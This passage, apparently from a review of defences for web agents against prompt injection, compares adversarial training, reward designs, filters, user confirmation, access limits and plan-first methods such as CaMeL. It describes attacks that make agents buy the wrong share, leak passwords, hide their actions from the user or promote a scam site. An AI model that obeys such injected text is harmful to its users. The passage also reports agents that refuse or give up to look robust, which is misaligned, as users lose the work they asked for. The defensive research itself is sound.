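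GPT-5.4, an attacker from outside the project, did much better. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, its adaptive attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained agent, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the final stage, imitation. Imitation had nearly stopped CoER's own attackers from succeeding, but it lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by less than two percentage points. The tasks were different too, but much of the benefit of imitation is probably specific to attacks like those in training. CoER's attacker and agent also start from the same model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs misses.

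#### A web agent trained in a simulator

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi and colleagues trained a web agent in two stages. The agent first practised ordinary tasks without injections. Training then alternated between the agent and the attacker, with the agent facing new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and clean tasks. They then tested the agent against Kimi K3, which was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the simulator, as scored by a judge model.

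| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 79.3 | 54.3 | not reported |
| Attack training only | 76.7 | 57.0 | not reported |
| Both stages | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |

After training, the agent's task completion rate under Kimi K3's attacks rose from 23.0% to 30.7%, but its completion rate without attacks also rose. The attacks lowered completion by 51.9 percentage points before training and 50.6 after, so the absolute drop hardly changed. The agent kept 31% of its attack-free completion rate before training and 38% after, which suggests some added resistance.

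The row for attack training alone is clearer evidence. Completion rose by 1.8 points without an attack and by 9.0 points under attack, though the attackers came from the same training. Training on ordinary tasks without injections also raised completion under attack by more than six points, perhaps because an agent that is better at completing tasks is harder to distract.

Hashmi and colleagues also ran some of the agents in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form. Success rose from 25.6% to 44.4%. This was a gain in ability, because the pages contained no injections and the agents had completed only the first stage. They did not test the agent that trained against attacks in a real browser, so its resistance to attacks there is unknown.

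### Using a strong attacker to train a product

OpenAI has used its attacker models on released products. It retrained the agent in its Atlas browser on attacks its attacker model had found, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version in December 2025. The announcement did not include attack success rates from before and after the retraining.

Wallace and colleagues added GPT-Red's injections to the same reinforcement learning that taught GPT-5.6 its ordinary skills. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for each model since GPT-5.2. To keep the test separate from the training, they measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left coding agents out of this training entirely.

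GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. In the scenarios from the public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. These results are compatible because Wallace and colleagues had chosen some of the held-out attacks for their strength. They also replayed the human competitors' attacks, and none worked. The grader had wrongly counted one as a success, which they corrected.

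The largest change was in resistance to text that imitates the model's private reasoning. In chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but these figures do not cover attacks on web pages. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its training on GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues do not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without them.

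A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a model with fixed weights, the same model with a tool for testing its injections, and an attacker that trained together with the defender. The defender facing the attacker that kept learning improved fastest and became the most resistant to new attacks. This experiment also used chat messages.

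OpenAI built both GPT-5.6 and the attacker, GPT-Red, and ran the tests. In the chat tests, GPT-Red wrote five of the six collections of attacks. If GPT-Red misses a type of attack, GPT-5.6 won't learn to resist it, and GPT-Red's attacks won't reveal the weakness. The human attacks are a useful check, but people wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Outside researchers have had more success against GPT-5.6 models. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* often broke GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra within ten attempts. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure of 4%, because the tasks were different and OpenAI's figure may describe another member of the GPT-5.6 family. But it suggests that the 4% figure holds only for particular attackers and tasks, and perhaps for only one of the models.

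### Agents that look robust because they give up

An agent that stops whenever it sees anything suspicious will have an attack success rate near zero, and so will one that is too weak to finish the attacker's task. Neither is much use to anyone. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of different models, in per cent, shows how misleading attack success can be when nobody reports completion as well:

| Agent | Clean tasks completed | Adaptive attack success | Safe completion, all tests |
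|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong Defender | 7.6 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 13.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3 | 7.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 0.8 | 74.7 |
| CoER | 79.6 | 0.3 | 76.3 |

Attacks succeeded less often against Lifelong Defender, which was trained against jailbreaks in chat, than against Qwen3.6-27B. But Lifelong Defender completed fewer than one task in twelve even when it wasn't under attack, so its lower attack success rate alone doesn't show that it is safer. Meta-SecAlign-8B completed only slightly more tasks, though its training is only partly responsible, because the model it is built on, Llama 3.1 8B, was already weak at using tools in *PIPETTE*'s tests.

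Task completion rates can also be misleading. Under adaptive attack, the untrained agent in *CoER* finished the user's task in 61.1% of runs, but it did so safely in only 39.6%. In the other 21.5% of runs, it finished the task and also did what the attacker wanted. A user would see a finished task and have no obvious reason to look further.

The rewards used in training influence which of these mistakes an agent makes:

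| Outcome | ARLAS and DMAST | CoER | RETA (security, task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | +1 | +1 | 1, 1 |
| Task failed, attack failed | −1 | −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Attack succeeded | −1 | −1 | 0, and 0 or 1 |

ARLAS and DMAST give an agent the lowest reward both when it fails the task and when it reveals a password. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving up, but training also gives it no reason to prefer a safe failure to a leak.

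CoER's rewards make that distinction. If an agent would finish a task safely with probability $p$ and be hijacked with probability $h$, attempting the task earns $p - h - 0.2(1-p-h)$ on average, and refusing earns $-0.2$. Attempting is better when $p > \tfrac{2}{3}h$. An agent that would be hijacked 30% of the time should therefore try if it would finish safely more than 20% of the time. A developer of a banking agent might want a stricter rule, and could get one by increasing the penalty for a hijack.

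RETA's agent gets the full security reward when it refuses. If the security and task rewards have equal weight, refusing earns as much as finishing the user's task while obeying the injection. He et al. found that the agent sometimes treated everything on a page as unusable, including values that the user's task required. Across six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, RETA's agent was hijacked 2.9% of the time and completed 55.8% of the user's tasks. An agent trained with Meta-SecAlign was hijacked 12.5% of the time and completed 69.2%. A bank would probably prefer RETA for its lower hijacking rate, but someone using an agent to compare hotels might reasonably accept more risk to get more tasks completed.

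Filters have a similar problem. PIGuard, a separate model that looks for injections in what the agent reads, cut the success rate of the template attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%, but it also cut task completion under attack from 44.5% to 33.8%. It did not help against the adaptive attacks, which succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the undefended agent. *WARD* lists false alarms on harmless pages and a delay at every step among the faults of existing guards. It tries to improve on them by training a guard for web agents against an attacker that adapts to it, using about 177,000 samples and a second collection of injections aimed at the guard.

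### Asking the user first

A confirmation step can stop an injection even if nothing has detected it. In the share example, the agent would show the user the order before placing it, and the user, who had asked for company A, could reject an order for company B. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and advises users to check these requests carefully.

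Confirmation requests take up the user's time and attention. An agent that asks about every click is hardly quicker than doing the task by hand, so in practice it asks only about a few kinds of action. Even then, nearly all the requests will be legitimate, and people get used to approving them. Confirmation can't stop an attack the user doesn't notice. To take an invented example, if a user reads half of the requests and notices a wrong company name in 80% of the ones that contain it, confirmation stops only 40% of the attacks that put a wrong company name in the request.

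If the agent's own model writes the request shown to the user, the injection may influence what the user reads. Thousands of attacks in the public competition kept the agent from revealing in its final reply what it had done. An ordinary program should therefore fill in the company, price and recipient in the request, taking them from the action that is about to run.

Requiring the user to confirm certain actions leaves three kinds of attack possible. Some do harm through actions that need no approval, such as marking an important email as read. Others change what the agent tells the user, like the fake DeBank site designed to make agents rank it first. The third kind deceives the user as well as the agent. A user may well approve a $3 payment for a software licence, since the site in that scam was also meant to fool human developers.

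### Limiting what the agent can reach

Restricting a web agent's access to the user's accounts limits the damage an injection can do. OpenAI advises people to run the Atlas agent logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, and otherwise to log in only to the sites the task needs. A logged-out agent can still compare flights or look up a drug's side effects, but an injection cannot make it send email from the user's account.

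The same applies to information. ARLAS and DMAST both put private data, such as passwords, in the agent's instructions and then trained it not to reveal them. After DMAST's training, the data still leaked in 21.4% of runs. If a task didn't require the password, withholding it would have prevented that leak, whatever the page contained.

Keeping an agent logged out of accounts prevents it from doing some of its most useful tasks, such as buying shares, answering emails or changing bookings. Logging it in to one site at a time is a reasonable compromise. This would have stopped the attacks in which text that MUZZLE placed on one site led the agent to do damage on another, provided that the agent had no way to log in to the second site. But users have to decide in advance what each task needs, and many will find it easier to leave the agent logged in to everything.

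An attacker can still misuse an account the agent is allowed to access, for example by getting an agent that trades shares to buy the wrong one. Spending limits, or permission to read email but not send it, would further reduce the damage but not prevent it. Even a logged-out agent can return false information or leak what the user typed into the request.

### Fixing the plan before reading the page

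According to He and colleagues, CaMeL makes a plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that the text cannot redirect the agent. In the share example, the plan would be to open the order form, enter company A and a quantity of one, and submit the form. The company and quantity both come from the user's request. Text on the page that names company B has no effect, because no later step uses a language model to choose the company.

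Sometimes a model still has to read the page. If the user wants to buy the stock that a newsletter recommends, one step of the plan must extract the stock's name from the newsletter. The model that reads the newsletter can supply the name but cannot add a step. An instruction in the newsletter to email the user's password to a stranger would fail, because no step in the plan sends email. This protection does not depend on the attacker's wording, so training a better attacker model would not weaken it.

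But the planted text can still change the name. Chow and colleagues left this outcome manipulation outside the scope of their plan-first defence, and it can harm the user as much as a hijacked agent would. Confirmation would help. A program could track which values came from untrusted text and ask the user to confirm only those, which would mean fewer interruptions than asking about every purchase.

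Planning first also makes the agent less flexible. It cannot follow a plan if the next step depends on what it reads, as when a user asks it to deal with whatever problem an email describes. On the web, somebody also has to describe each site's operations in advance, as Chow and colleagues did by hand, and update the descriptions when the site changes. That is practical for a few banks and shops, but much less so for an agent that people expect to use on any page.

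It is hard to say how this compares with adversarial training. He and colleagues did not test RETA against CaMeL because they consider current benchmarks unfair to one or the other. On some tasks, an early plan makes the injection irrelevant, so the planner passes without handling any risk, while on others the agent needs to act on what it reads, so the planner cannot finish. A fair test would need tasks in which the agent must use untrusted text to decide what to do, and a way to tell legitimate use of the text from obedience to it.
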